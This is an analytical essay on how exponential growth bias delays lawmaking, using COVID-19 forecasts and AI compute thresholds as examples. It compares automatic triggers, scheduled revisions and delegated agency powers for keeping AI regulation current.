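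### Exponential growth bias in lawmaking

*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) offers a psychological explanation for why laws come late. Officials may underestimate exponential threats themselves, or they may understand a threat but answer to voters who underestimate it. In both cases, governments will tend to wait until the harm is overwhelming. The paper applies this mainly to COVID-19 and climate change, and mentions AI as a technology that regulation may fail to keep up with.

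Teichman and Zamir acknowledge that nobody can make a strong causal claim about the effect of exponential growth bias on policy. Their examples are consistent with late responses, but most have other explanations too. For example, cutting carbon emissions is costly now and brings most of its benefits later, which would discourage even a government that understood the growth perfectly. A fair test would also need cases in which governments acted early or overreacted, but Teichman and Zamir chose cases where the law was late.

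A little evidence that people underestimate exponential growth comes from people close to government. Some participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 study were members of Pennsylvania's Joint Conservation Committee, a body of the state legislature. But the study used the flawed task of extending a series of five numbers, and it could not show whether the bias affected how anyone voted.

Better evidence supports Teichman and Zamir's main recommendation, to give experts a larger role. In April 2020, researchers asked experts and members of the public in Britain to predict how many people in the country would catch COVID-19 by the end of the year. The median prediction was 4 million among experts and 250,000 among the public, compared with a later figure of about 6.4 million. Both medians were too low, the experts' by a factor of 1.6 and the public's by a factor of 26.

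Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled because Republicans have followed Trump in rejecting calls for regulation. Expert forecasts would not remove that obstacle. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. If a law then passes, the change of majority will be a more likely reason than legislators understanding exponential growth better.

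### Whether better intuition would help slow institutions

A better intuition for exponential growth can help legislators write better laws, even though it cannot speed up legislation. When EU negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 operations in December 2023, GPT-4 was already above it. If they had wanted the law to cover only the very largest models when enforcement began, they would have needed a threshold far above the computation used to train GPT-4. Someone who understands compounding would ask how large training runs will be when a law takes effect and five years later.

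This still requires a forecast of the growth rate. Over the 32 months between agreement and enforcement, threefold annual growth produces a 19-fold increase, while fivefold annual growth produces a 70-fold increase. If legislators set the threshold for the faster rate and growth slowed, the law could cover nobody. They would do better to write a rule that can change with the technology.

| Remedy | Example | Time needed to adapt | Main weakness |
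|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | A threshold at one tenth of the largest training run | Almost none | It can follow the wrong measurement |
| Scheduled revision | Britain's five-year carbon budgets | Months to years | The schedule may be too slow |
| Delegated powers | The Commission's power to change its threshold | Days to months | It needs a capable agency and limits on abuse |

An automatic trigger removes the need to persuade anyone that growth will continue. But each year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would rise fivefold while training became 2.5 times more efficient. At those rates, after about 11 months a developer could match today's leading model without being covered. Such a rule would suit a law about the newest models much better than one about a specific danger. A false alarm, such as the 2014 Ebola forecast, can also set off any trigger. And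 a trigger helps only if officials have already drafted the measures that should follow, which Britain had not done before March 2020.

Scheduled reviews give elected officials a regular occasion to decide whether to change a threshold. Teichman and Zamir recommend the model of Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, under which an expert committee advises on an emissions limit for each five-year period and elected politicians make the final decision. Five years is reasonable for the climate, but training compute that grows fivefold a year would increase 3,125-fold in that time. California's yearly recommendations suit AI better, although the legislature can ignore them. If the law instead put the department's recommended threshold into effect unless legislators voted against it, the threshold would be updated even if they did nothing.

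Delegated powers are the most flexible because an agency can consider growth, efficiency and actual abilities together, but in practice they depend on the agency having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a US government center would have to evaluate advanced models before release. The center could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. An agency too small to finish its evaluations on time would therefore have little real power.

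More staff would not solve every problem with testing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that mandatory risk reports might be easy to game, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. An agency would need the authority to ask for more than the documents a company prepares for it.

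Delegation also requires deciding who restrains the agency. Amodei wanted the power to block models to cover only four named risks, with protection against political favoritism. The June order suggests further conditions, such as requiring the agency to publish its reasons within a few days and letting an order expire unless the agency justifies it in public. Officials could still act within days under those conditions, and the public debate would follow while the order was in force.
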